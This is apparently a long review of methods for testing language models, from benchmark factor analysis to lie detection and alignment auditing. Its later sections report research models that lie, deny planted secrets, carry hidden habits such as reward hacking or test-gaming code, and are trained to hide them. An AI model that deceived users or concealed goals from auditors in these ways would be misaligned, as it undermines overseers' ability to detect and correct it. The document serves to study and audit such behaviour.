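To decide how many components to take seriously, Epoch AI compared them with components from random tables of the same size. Only the first was clearly larger than chance would produce, and the second was borderline. Models that scored high on the second component were good at using tools and computers but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The component was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all OpenAI models.

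Many models had no score on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of similar models. This method may have strengthened the general component, since it assumes that models with similar scores on some tests have similar scores on others.

### Why the studies disagree

The choice of models can determine whether a general factor appears. In the invented table, models A to D each average 68, and models E to H each average 52. If we analyse only A to D, the correlation between algebra and history falls from 0.40 to −0.74. The general factor came from the gap between the stronger and weaker halves of the table.

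For real models, much of this gap is due to time. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings, but warns that benchmarks covering many years tend to show higher correlations. Almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release date explains some, but not most, of the general component.

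Krakauer also argues that the general component has weakened since late 2024 as models have specialised. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models released since September 2024. But the scores of four models always fit into three components, so the largest would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

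The choice of tests also affects which factors appear. Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor came mainly from four tasks that measured how well a model predicts text or tells grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, so no such factor could appear. *ADELE technical blog* cites the conflict between studies that found three factors and those that found one to argue that this kind of analysis needs a suitable population of models and a wide range of tests.

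The scale of the scores can change the number of factors. Kearns analysed 19 reasoning and language tasks using plain accuracy, and one factor accounted for 72% of the explained variation. Kearns then converted each score to log-odds, with an allowance for guessing, and three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Log-odds give more weight to differences near the top and bottom of a response curve. Without the allowance for guessing, for example, an improvement from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while an improvement from 95% to 99% adds 1.65.

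Model size explains some of the agreement between tests, since removing its effect lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns suspects that the single dominant factor was mostly a measure of size, but size explained only about 47% of the variation in that factor. The three factors appeared whether or not the analysis included size, so the change of scale was enough to produce them.

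Removing a general factor to look for smaller ones can itself produce negative correlations. Krakauer removed the first component from the scores on five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a sign of specialised abilities that the general component had hidden. However, because that component gave the five benchmarks nearly equal weights, removing it leaves scores that add up to roughly zero for each model, so one score can be higher only if others are lower. Five scores that add up to zero and vary equally must have an average correlation of −0.25, whatever abilities the models have.

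The pairs that stayed positive are better evidence of specialised abilities. Competition mathematics and difficult science questions still had a correlation of 0.59. But when Krakauer analysed two periods separately, it was 0.92 in the first and 0.13 in the second. With so few models in each period, the drop might be a real change or noise.

### A factor need not be a part of any model

A factor describes how models differ from one another, and it needn't correspond to a part of any one model, even if it appears in every study. Houses with more bathrooms tend to have larger garages because wealthier buyers pay for both. A "luxury" factor would summarise this pattern well, but no part of a house connects the bathrooms to the garage. Similarly, a company with a larger budget can collect more algebra problems and more history books. Its model will then improve at both subjects even if it uses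 entirely separate procedures for them.

Epoch AI calls the two possibilities "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the contingent case, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they work on many at once because customers want models that can do many things. Both cases could produce almost the same table of scores. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

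A more direct check would be to measure an ability that no developer had trained for and see whether it still rose with the general component. Epoch AI suggests this but points out that outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unfamiliar to a model.

Conversely, a component can exist without producing a factor. If every model in the table has an equally good component for recognising which language a text is in, they will all get the same score on a test of that ability. Factor analysis depends on differences between models, so it won't detect the component, however important it is to each model.

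Another problem is that related models don't provide independent evidence. Suppose a table contains 50 slightly modified copies of one model and 50 of another. Any two tests on which the original models differ will have a correlation close to 1 or −1, since the hundred rows contain little more information than two. Public collections include many such copies. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept only 591, partly to remove redundant ones. Models from different companies also learn from overlapping collections of web text, which, as Krakauer notes, may make their scores rise together without any shared mechanism.

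Factors can still be useful for prediction, just as a luxury factor would help predict whether a house has a swimming pool. Kearns reports that Ruan and colleagues used three components to predict how stronger models would do on more complex tasks, and that these predictions were better than ones based on model size or the amount of computation used in training.

### Measuring how the parts of one model respond

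To find structure within a model, researchers need a table about that model alone. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) build one in *Structural Inference*. The table's rows are small changes to the training data, its columns are components of the model, and each entry, called a susceptibility, measures how strongly a component responds to a change. Applying the same kind of analysis to this table avoids the objection about differences between models. However, the method is not a behavioural test, because researchers need white-box access to alter the model's weights and measure the effects.

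Suppose the training text changed from ordinary text to a mixture in which a fraction *h* was computer code. The susceptibility of a component is the rate at which some measurement of it, φ, would change as *h* rose from zero:

χ = (1/*n*β) × d⟨φ⟩/d*h*, at *h* = 0

Here ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ over many possible sets of weights. Sets with lower error contribute more to the average, and the number of training examples, *n*, and a constant, β, determine how much more. In practice, the researchers restrict the average to weights close to the trained ones.

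They don't have to retrain the model, because they prove that the same quantity equals

χ = −Cov(φ, Δ*L*)

where Δ*L* is the model's average error on the new text minus its average error on the original text. Cov is covariance, which is a correlation before the final division, like the 80 for algebra and geometry. The researchers make many slightly altered versions of one component's weights, keeping the rest of the model fixed. For each version they record φ, which is how much the alteration raises the model's average error, and Δ*L*. They then calculate whether the two rise and fall together.

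The new text can be as small as a single token in its context. Suppose the text so far is "Prior Art … Prior" and the researchers want to know whether a component helps to predict "Art" or "to" as the next token. With invented figures:

| Weights of the component | Change in average error (φ) | Change in error on "Art" | Change in error on "to" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
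| Altered slightly | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Altered more | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

For "Art", subtracting the change in average error leaves 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which have a covariance of 0.013 with φ, so the susceptibility is −0.013. Damaging the component makes "Art" harder to predict, which suggests the component normally helps predict it. For "to", the susceptibility is +0.013, which suggests the component normally makes it less likely.

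Baker and colleagues tried the method on a language model with 3 million weights. Its components were 16 attention heads, in two layers of eight. Attention heads are the units of a transformer that carry information between positions in the text. They calculated susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of several collections of text, then ran a principal component analysis on each layer's results.

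The first component accounted for 95% of the variation in one layer and 99% in the other. All the heads contributed to it similarly, and it mainly separated the beginnings of words from their endings. The second accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it divided the heads into two groups. One group consisted of exactly the five heads that earlier research had identified as the model's induction circuit, which continues a repeated phrase by finding what came next the last time. The researchers found the same division in all four separately trained models they examined.

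The mechanism they were looking for was therefore in a component that accounted for less than 2% of the variation. A component's share of the variation is a poor guide to its importance for the model's internal structure. However, the analysis alone didn't identify the induction circuit. The researchers recognised it because some of them had worked out, in an earlier study, which heads belonged to it. The third component seemed to involve heads that match brackets, but the correspondence was less clear.

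### Clusters of similar responses

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million weights. Chemists use spectroscopy to infer a molecule's structure from the frequencies of light it absorbs. In place of light, the researchers used 780,000 tokens, each in its context, and recorded how every attention head responded to each token.

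They first removed the response that all the tokens had in common, which would otherwise have hidden the smaller differences. Next, they linked each token to the tokens with the most similar responses and searched for clusters with many links inside them and few leading out. They found 510 clusters.

Identical tokens sometimes fall into different clusters according to their use. Asterisks that mean multiplication are separated from those that mark italics, and the opening bracket in *f*(*x*) is separated from those in a list numbered (a), (b), (c). Other clusters contain different tokens with the same function, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would". The clusters therefore depend on more than which token comes next.

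Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the activations of Pythia-70M, a larger model in the same family. About half of the clusters (259) matched a feature. They also calculated susceptibilities for models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and tokens from the same cluster still tended to have similar responses, while random groups of tokens did not.

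That similarity across models may come from their training text. All the Pythia models were trained on the same collection, and any good predictor of that text has to distinguish multiplication signs from italics. A cluster shows that the model responds consistently to a pattern, but it isn't necessarily a separate part of the model, unlike the induction circuit, which appears to be one. A cluster may involve many heads, and two clusters may involve the same heads.

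Searching the larger models directly produced fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. The larger models may have a more complicated structure that this method separates less well, or the estimates may be noisier because there are more weights to vary. The method also needs more computation as the number of components grows, because it samples altered weights separately for each one. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a leading commercial model.

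## Combining tests on a single model

Factor analysis needs scores from many models. A tester with only one model can instead give it several tasks under several conditions and look at how its scores change together.

### Plotting one task against another

State-trace analysis, which the psychologist Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, plots a subject's scores on one task against its scores on another. Each condition supplies one point. Suppose a tester asks two language models to add numbers and to sort lists. The questions are in English or Welsh, with varying amounts of irrelevant text in front of them. Here are some invented scores:

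| Condition | Addition, both models | Sorting, model A | Sorting, model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, no extra text | 96% | 90% | 90% |
| English, some extra text | 88% | 74% | 74% |
| English, a lot of extra text | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Welsh, no extra text | 80% | 62% | 90% |
| Welsh, some extra text | 65% | 45% | 74% |
| Welsh, a lot of extra text | 45% | 28% | 50% |

Model A's six points lie on one rising curve, because ranking the conditions by addition score gives the same order as ranking them by sorting score. A single unobserved quantity, or latent variable, could explain this. For example, Welsh and irrelevant text might both make the model worse at picking out its instructions, a skill both tasks require. The English and Welsh points also overlap. If every Welsh score had been below every English score, one rising curve could have joined the two sets even if they had different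 causes.

Model B's points don't fit such a curve. It scores 88% on addition and 74% on sorting in English with some extra text, and 80% and 90% in Welsh with none. A single variable that helps both tasks can't explain why addition gets worse while sorting gets better, because it would have to be both higher and lower in the second condition. At least two variables must have changed, perhaps the model's ability to ignore irrelevant text and its familiarity with Welsh number words.

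The argument relies on an 8-point difference in addition accuracy. With 100 problems per condition, that difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so model B's pattern could be noise. With 1,000 problems per condition, the standard error is about 1.6 points.

It also assumes that the variable helps both tasks. A model that gives more weight to the start of a prompt may do better on one task and worse on another. Ashby and Bamber (2022) explain in *State trace analysis* that a single varying quantity then still produces a single curve, but not necessarily a rising one. More generally, if *r* quantities vary across *r* or more tasks, the points form an *r*-dimensional shape. This is similar to the method for finding a model's width from the rank of its logits, except that the shape can be curved. But some winding curve passes through any six points, so a tester who allows for curves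 that turn needs many more conditions.

If the points lie on one rising curve, there is no double dissociation, but there may be a single one, because the curve can include a stretch where only one score changes. Ashby and Bamber also warn that the analysis counts the quantities that vary, which may differ from the number of systems. One system can have two settings that vary, and two systems can rise and fall together.

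Yeates, Wills and colleagues demonstrated this in *State-Trace Analysis* (2014), using small neural networks whose design they knew. The networks learned to predict the next symbol in sequences made up of two symbols. For one group, every third symbol matched the symbol two places before it, and for another it differed from it. The researchers plotted how well the networks had learned one rule against how well they had learned the other, at seven stages of training. They used two learning rates (the setting that determines how much each error changes the weights) and expected the higher rate only to move the networks along the same curve faster.

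A recurrent network, which feeds its previous internal activity back in at each step, unexpectedly produced two curves, even though it had no separate system for either rule. A simpler network, with no such loop and only one layer of trainable weights, produced a single curve. The amount of training and the learning rate both varied, and they had the same kind of effect only in the simpler network.

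The statistical evidence for two curves is weaker than it looks. Adding the learning rate to a straight-line fit raised the share of variation the fit explained from 94.6% to 98.1%, but a single bent curve could also cause such an improvement. The researchers also relied on how the plot looked.

### Adding up stages

The psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed a related method for response times in 1969. His additive-factors method assumes that a task consists of separate stages, each finishing before the next begins, so the total time is the sum of the stage times. If two manipulations affect different stages, their effects should add up. If they affect the same stage, they will usually interact, so their combined effect will be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

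A transformer goes through the same layers for every token, however hard the question, so its time per token reveals little. But a reasoning model usually writes more tokens on harder problems, and a tester can use that number instead. Suppose a model first works out what a word problem is asking and then does the arithmetic:

| Average tokens of working | Short numbers | Long numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
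| Clear wording | 200 | 500 |
| Confusing wording | 260 | 560 |

Confusing wording adds 60 tokens whether the problem's numbers are short or long, which is consistent with wording and number length affecting two separate stages. If problems with both confusing wording and long numbers took 700 tokens instead of 560, the wording would add 200 tokens when the numbers are long, and the two manipulations would probably affect a common stage.

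For accuracy, the effects should multiply if both stages must succeed and their errors are independent. Suppose the model understands 100% of clearly worded problems and 90% of confusingly worded ones, and gets 90% of short calculations and 60% of long ones right. Its accuracy on problems with short and long calculations is then 90% and 60% with clear wording, and 81% and 54% with confusing wording. Confusing wording removes a tenth of the successes in both cases, so the effects add on a logarithmic scale, even though the unequal drops of nine and six percentage points might look like an interaction.

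The assumption of separate stages is doubtful for language models. A reasoning model can reread the question halfway through a calculation, and a misreading can change which numbers it multiplies. Even a perfectly additive result doesn't show which stage comes first.

### Multiplying the evidence

A tester can use Bayes' rule to combine results from tests that have little in common but bear on the same question. The tester starts with the odds between two hypotheses and, for each result, multiplies them by how many times more probable that result is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

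Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to add by a general procedure or by recalling memorised sums. The model then gets a base-9 sum right, which is 60% likely if it uses the procedure and 20% likely if it relies on memory. This result favours the procedure by 3 to 1. Suppose two further tests, one with unfamiliar symbols for the digits and one with very long numbers, also favour it by 3 to 1. If the three tests are independent, the odds are 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, and the probability that the model uses the procedure has risen from 50% to 96%.

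Suppose the other two tests only reword the first, for example from "add 27 and 35 in base 9" to "what is 27 plus 35 in base 9?" A model that got the first version right will almost certainly get the others right, whatever method it uses. If the probability of another success is 98% under one hypothesis and 95% under the other, each further success multiplies the odds by only 1.03. The final odds are 3.2 to 1, or a probability of 76%. A tester who treated the three successes as independent would be far too confident.

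Tests are independent here if, once we knew which hypothesis was true, knowing one result wouldn't help us predict another. Starting a new conversation for each question stops one answer from influencing the next, but it doesn't make the tests independent. If the model misinterprets base-9 notation, it will fail every base-9 test regardless of how it adds. A cautious tester can count a group of similar tests as one.

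The probability of a hypothesis also depends on which alternatives the tester includes. Suppose the tester adds a third hypothesis, that the model estimates the size of the answer and works out the last digit separately, and this predicts the three results as well as the general procedure does. If all three hypotheses were equally likely at first, the final odds are 27 to 27 to 1. The general procedure then has a probability of only 49%, although it is still 27 times as likely as memorisation.

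### Choosing the most informative test

Before running a test, a tester can calculate how much it is likely to reveal. The expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, over the possible results. Two equally likely hypotheses leave one bit of uncertainty, so no test between them can gain more than that. Here are three possible tests of addition, with invented probabilities:

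| Test | Correct if the model uses a general procedure | Correct if it recalls sums | Expected information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-digit sum in base 10 | 95% | 90% | 0.007 bits |
| Two-digit sum in base 9 | 80% | 20% | 0.278 bits |
| Ten-digit sum in base 9 | 30% | 1% | 0.141 bits |

On the second test, the model is equally likely to answer correctly or incorrectly, so the result has one bit of uncertainty. If the tester knew which hypothesis was true, 0.722 bits would remain, because the model would still sometimes give the less likely answer. The test therefore provides 0.278 bits of information about which hypothesis is true, about 40 times as much as the ordinary sum.

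On average, the shorter base-9 sum is more informative than the ten-digit sum. A correct answer to the ten-digit sum would be the strongest single result, favouring the general procedure over memorisation by 30 to 1. But even a model that uses the procedure would usually get that sum wrong, and a wrong answer favours memorisation by only 1.4 to 1.

If the system always behaves the same way, a single disagreement can eliminate many hypotheses at once. Verma (2021), in *Data Efficient Algorithms and Interpretability Requirements for Personalized Assessment*, uses this to find out what a robot or simulated agent can do. For example, a program queries a delivery system about what would happen if it loaded a package onto a truck, drove to another place and unloaded it, and the system returns the number of steps it could complete and the final situation.

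The program chooses plans for which two partial descriptions of the system predict different replies. If one description includes the claim that a truck can load a package from another town, and the reply contradicts it, the program discards every fuller description that includes that claim. With 20 yes-or-no details there are about a million full descriptions, but 20 questions would be enough if each settled one detail. In two simulated environments, both fully visible and without randomness, the program found the correct description after an average of 201 and 252 questions. The descriptions covered when each action works and what it changes, but not how the system chooses its actions.

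### Detecting lies from unrelated answers

A tester can also combine many answers that each reveal little. Suppose a model says yes to a certain kind of question 60% of the time if it has just lied, and 40% of the time if it hasn't. A guess based on one answer would be right 60% of the time. If the answers to 48 such questions were independent, a model that had just lied would say yes about 29 times on average and one that hadn't about 19 times, so a cut-off at 24 would classify about 92% of cases correctly. But if the model always gave the same answer to all 48 questions, the tester would still be right only 60% of the time.

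Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, built a lie detector on this principle. They counted a false answer as a lie only if the model normally answered the same question correctly. After a suspected lie, they asked 48 fixed yes-or-no questions: 24 about lying, 10 factual (such as whether Venezuela is in Asia), and 14 ambiguous or meaningless. Before each question, they reset the conversation to the point just after the suspected lie to make the answers less correlated.

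A logistic regression then estimated the probability of a lie from a sum of the answers, with each question given its own weight. The researchers fitted the weights using lies and honest answers that they had instructed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to give. Fitting all the weights together helps account for dependence between the answers, because two questions that always get the same answer share the weight that one of them would have had alone.

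The detector had an AUROC above 0.99 on new topics, meaning it almost always rated a lie as more suspicious than an honest answer. It scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on versions of GPT-3 that the researchers had trained to lie. It scored 0.76 on role-played situations that gave the model a motive to lie but no instruction to do so, such as selling a phone with a poor battery. When the model agreed with a wrong answer suggested by a user, the detector scored only 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

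More detailed outputs helped. For the role-played lies, the researchers also trained separate detectors on each kind of question, using either the yes-or-no answers or the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no":

| Questions | AUROC from answers | AUROC from probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About lying | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Factual | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Ambiguous or meaningless | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The detector seems to have measured whether the model was likely to lie next, since its estimates correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with the rate of later lies. It was not simply recognising false statements, because the estimated probability of a lie stayed low when Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced an honest model's correct answer with a wrong one. It could give a false alarm when a prompt told a model to lie but the model hadn't yet done so.

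The method did badly in a harder test three years later. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to act on a secret and deny it. One treated every user as a woman, for example by choosing feminine word endings in French, but said it had no information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed it was using the secret.

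They refitted the detector for each model and used probabilities instead of plain answers. Its median balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers) was 0.85 when they instructed the original models to lie about trivia, but 0.50, the same as guessing, on the models with secrets. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.93 to 0.62, so a better cut-off would not have restored its earlier accuracy.

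The detector also did poorly when the researchers gave a model a secret through its prompt, so training was not the only cause. The type of lie may matter more. The GPT-3 models from 2023 had learned to play an assistant that always lies, which could affect their answers to almost any question. A model that lies about one secret may answer everything else normally.

A judge model that read the reasoning did best on the secrets, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But this figure overstates its accuracy, because the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the secret. Cooney and colleagues conclude that none of the detectors they tried can support a confident claim about what a model believes.

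### Letting a language model choose the tests

Language models can now design and run their own tests and revise their explanations. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to work out three kinds of hidden system: short programs that process lists, rules for strings of letters, and equations that rank collections of goods. GPT-4o either saw only random examples or started with ten examples and could then query the system up to 50 times.

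One hidden rule allowed some number of As, then the same number of Bs, then twice as many Cs, as in AABBCCCC. Every string the system produced also fitted a looser rule, "As, then Bs, then Cs". More such strings could make the looser rule less probable, but disproving it would take a query about a string such as ABBCC, which the looser rule allows and the hidden rule forbids.

When given only random examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten, while statistical programs designed for each kind of system kept improving up to 100. GPT-4o continued to improve when it could choose its own queries. Letting it write an analysis before choosing them raised its scores by a further 9% to 44%, depending on the kind of system.

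The queries were not especially informative in themselves. When the researchers gave the same queries and results to another copy of GPT-4o, it did worse than the copy that had chosen them. The researchers attribute the difference to the benefit of testing one's own hypotheses. However, the second copy also lacked the first copy's written analysis, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of choosing queries from the benefit of having that analysis.

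Geng and colleagues also examined 20 bad failures for each kind of system when GPT-4o had only random examples. It had invented needlessly complicated rules in 17 of the 20 failures on programs and overlooked evidence in 16 of the 20 on equations.

Other researchers have tried this approach on imitations of parts of a neural network. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions, some of which imitate a neuron that responds to one concept. For these synthetic neurons, they instructed a language model to judge whether a word was related to the concept, and used its probability of saying yes as the neuron's response. An agent based on GPT-4 could enter any words and see the responses.

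In one case the hidden concept was road transport. The agent tried a few unrelated words and found that "car" scored 0.98. It then tried other vehicles. "Bus" scored 0.98 and "motorcycle" 0.95, but "boat" and "airplane" scored almost zero. It concluded that the neuron responds to ground transportation. This was close but too broad, because "train" had scored only 0.13.

Even the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its choice of inputs was a large part of the problem with concept neurons. It tended to start with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a neuron that responds only to spiders or to the *New York Times*. To score a description, another model used it to pick the right example out of three, so guessing would succeed a third of the time:

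| GPT-4's success rate | Concept neurons | Factual relations, such as country to capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose all its own inputs | 56% | 78% |
| Saw ten supplied examples only | 89% | 74% |
| Saw the examples, then chose more inputs | 89% | 92% |

For concept neurons, two relevant words among the ten examples were enough, and further experiments added nothing. For factual relations, the agent did best with both the examples and further experiments. Some of these functions had exceptions, such as returning no capital for countries in Asia, and ten examples might easily not include one.

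The agents also overlooked small irregular regions. In MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, Rott Shaham attributes this to the agents taking too few samples there. But more samples don't help if the agent misreads them. In one example, GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50. The outputs fell steeply between about 5 and 8, but GPT-4's final description put the fall between −6 and 0. Agents based on the weaker Llama 2 models often made up outputs without running the function.

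GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old, so these success rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the difficulty still appears in newer work. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that open models trying to discover hidden equations by experiment solved at most 12.6% of them without worked examples, and did worse as the equations became more complex.

One remedy is to let the language model propose questions and have a separate program pick the one with the highest expected information gain. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a version of Battleship in which a player asks questions to locate hidden ships. Many language models asked less informative questions than 42 human players did. The selection program raised the information gained per question by up to 0.227 bits, to about 94% of the achievable maximum.

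A program that chooses experiments needs a list of hypotheses, and for an unknown system the full list is far too long to check. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) uses a language model to suggest a manageable set, then picks the experiment that best distinguishes between them. If the true explanation isn't in the set, an experiment can distinguish well between the suggested hypotheses without helping to find the true one.

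Some benchmarks provide counterexamples to wrong guesses. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) uses one in which an agent can submit its best guess at a hidden program and receive an input on which the guess is wrong, if there is one. The benchmark's designers can provide these inputs because they have each program's code and can test the guess against it. Outside testers don't have the equivalent code for a commercial language model, so they have to search for counterexamples by querying it.

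## Checking the inferences against known internals

A tester who concludes that a language model has a hidden goal usually can't check the conclusion, because nobody knows what goals the model has. Researchers therefore try their methods on models in which they have planted a goal, a fact or a habit. If a method misses what they planted, or reports a hidden goal in a model that has none, there is little reason to trust it on a commercial model.

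### Planting a habit

Researchers usually plant something in a model by training an existing one further. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 habits in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each habit in two ways. In one, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the habit, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents, which reported that tests of an assistant called PRISM-4 had revealed the habit. A prompt then told the model that it was PRISM-4, without mentioning the habit.

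Many of the models admitted their habit when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. According to their summary from March 2026, models trained on documents had admitted the habit on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations on about 9%. A milder version of the training only gave the models answers to imitate that didn't reveal the habit. A stricter version also penalised admissions, and cut the rates to about 2% and 1%.

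The researchers trained 56 models, one for each combination of 14 habits, two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them. They checked that every model still showed its habit more often than the original Llama did. Without this check, a tester's failure to find a habit might only mean that the training hadn't worked.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In an auditing game, one group plants something in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model a reward-hacking objective, which means pursuing high scores from the system that grades it in training, whether or not that involves doing what its developers want. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams found the objective.

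A human team can play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that can play the same game many times from the same starting point. The agent can talk to the model, search the training data and use tools for examining the model's internals. In one example, it used one of these tools and found signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model.

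The agent won 13% of its games. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Winning depended on the internal tools and the search of the training data, which a tester with only black-box access doesn't have. The researchers also used this game while developing the agent, so it may do worse on a new one.

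### Comparing tools on 56 models

Testing tools on a single planted goal can't show which ones work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigate each of their 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could always hold ordinary conversations with the model it was investigating, and usually had one other tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if another model judged any of them correct.

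Three of the tools need only inputs and outputs, although an ordinary chat window doesn't offer these tools. In prefilling, the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In text completion, the model continues plain text with no conversation around it. Each tool also had a version in which a helper model wrote a varied set of inputs and ran them all.

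| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |

The unassisted tools made no difference, partly because the agent hardly used them. The agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. The success rates therefore depend on the agent's skill as well as on the information each tool can supply.

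This also applies to the white-box tools, which included sparse autoencoders, steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations), and a second model trained to describe activations in words. One planted habit was to write programs that only return the answers a test expects. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable agent might rank the tools differently.

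On models with the milder concealment training, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the models had been trained on documents, but made almost no difference if they had been trained on conversations. On models with the stricter training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering towards honesty did worst, with an overall success rate of 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

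The success of the best black-box tool, assisted text completion, also depended on how the researchers had planted the habits. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. The four groups were the same size, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4 may well produce another when given plain text to continue. Auditors can't expect this to work on a goal that arose in some other way. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stricter concealment training, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

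One habit was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely revealed it, and none of the white-box tools helped. With assisted user sampling, the models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the habit in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two models with milder concealment training, and in 14 of 16 on the other. Three of the five white-box tools recorded activations on 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts came from an Anthropic researcher, those activations may have contained no trace of the habit.

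### Planted secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied models that use a piece of information but deny having it. Some gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Some followed a coded instruction in the prompt but refused to reveal what it said. Others always answered as if the user were a woman, or always as if the user were a man, but claimed not to know the user's gender. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret. It was told what kind of secret to look for, so random guesses about gender would be right half the time.

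When the prompts asked for the secret directly, prefilling and a form of user sampling had success rates above 90% on the coded instructions and on gender. In prefilling, the tester writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:". White-box tools also helped on these two kinds of secret, but less. Almost nothing worked on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Success improved notably when the researchers combined prefilling with a request for the word in another language.

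Cywiński and colleagues explain why the white-box tools did worse. A model can refuse to reveal a user's gender without using that information, so its activations during the refusal may not contain it. On ordinary questions, where the secret affects the answer, information from the activations usually improved the guesses significantly, while the same kind of information from the original model, before the secret was planted, mostly didn't. White-box testers, like black-box testers, therefore have to find an input that makes the model use what they are looking for.

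### Traces of narrow training

In an earlier draft of that paper, the white-box tools looked much better at finding the secret word because Cywiński and colleagues had trained the models only on examples related to the secret, which biased the activations towards it. For the later version, they added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this problem is widespread. They ran a model on random web text before and after its narrow training, and subtracted the old activations from the new ones. Suppose that two of the activations change from (2.0, 1.0) to (2.3, 1.0) at the start of a news story, and from (0.5, 3.0) to (0.8, 3.0) at the start of an unrelated film review. The difference is (0.3, 0) both times, because the training has shifted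 the activations in the same direction regardless of the text.

The researchers averaged such differences over 10,000 texts, using only the first five tokens of each, and translated the result into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary". When they added the average difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a method for baking cakes.

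They then asked an agent based on GPT-5 to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on, and another model graded its answers from 1 to 5:

| What the agent had | Broad subject found (grade 2 or more) | Important details found (grade 4 or more) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Answers only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

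White-box access worked far better than black-box access in Minder's study, whereas black-box tools worked better in *AuditBench*. However, the two studies gave their agents different tools. The white-box tools in *AuditBench* examined only the finished model, while Minder's white-box agent could also see how training had changed it. Minder's black-box agent could only send ordinary prompts, without assisted prefilling or text completion. Neither study therefore settles which kind of access is better in general.

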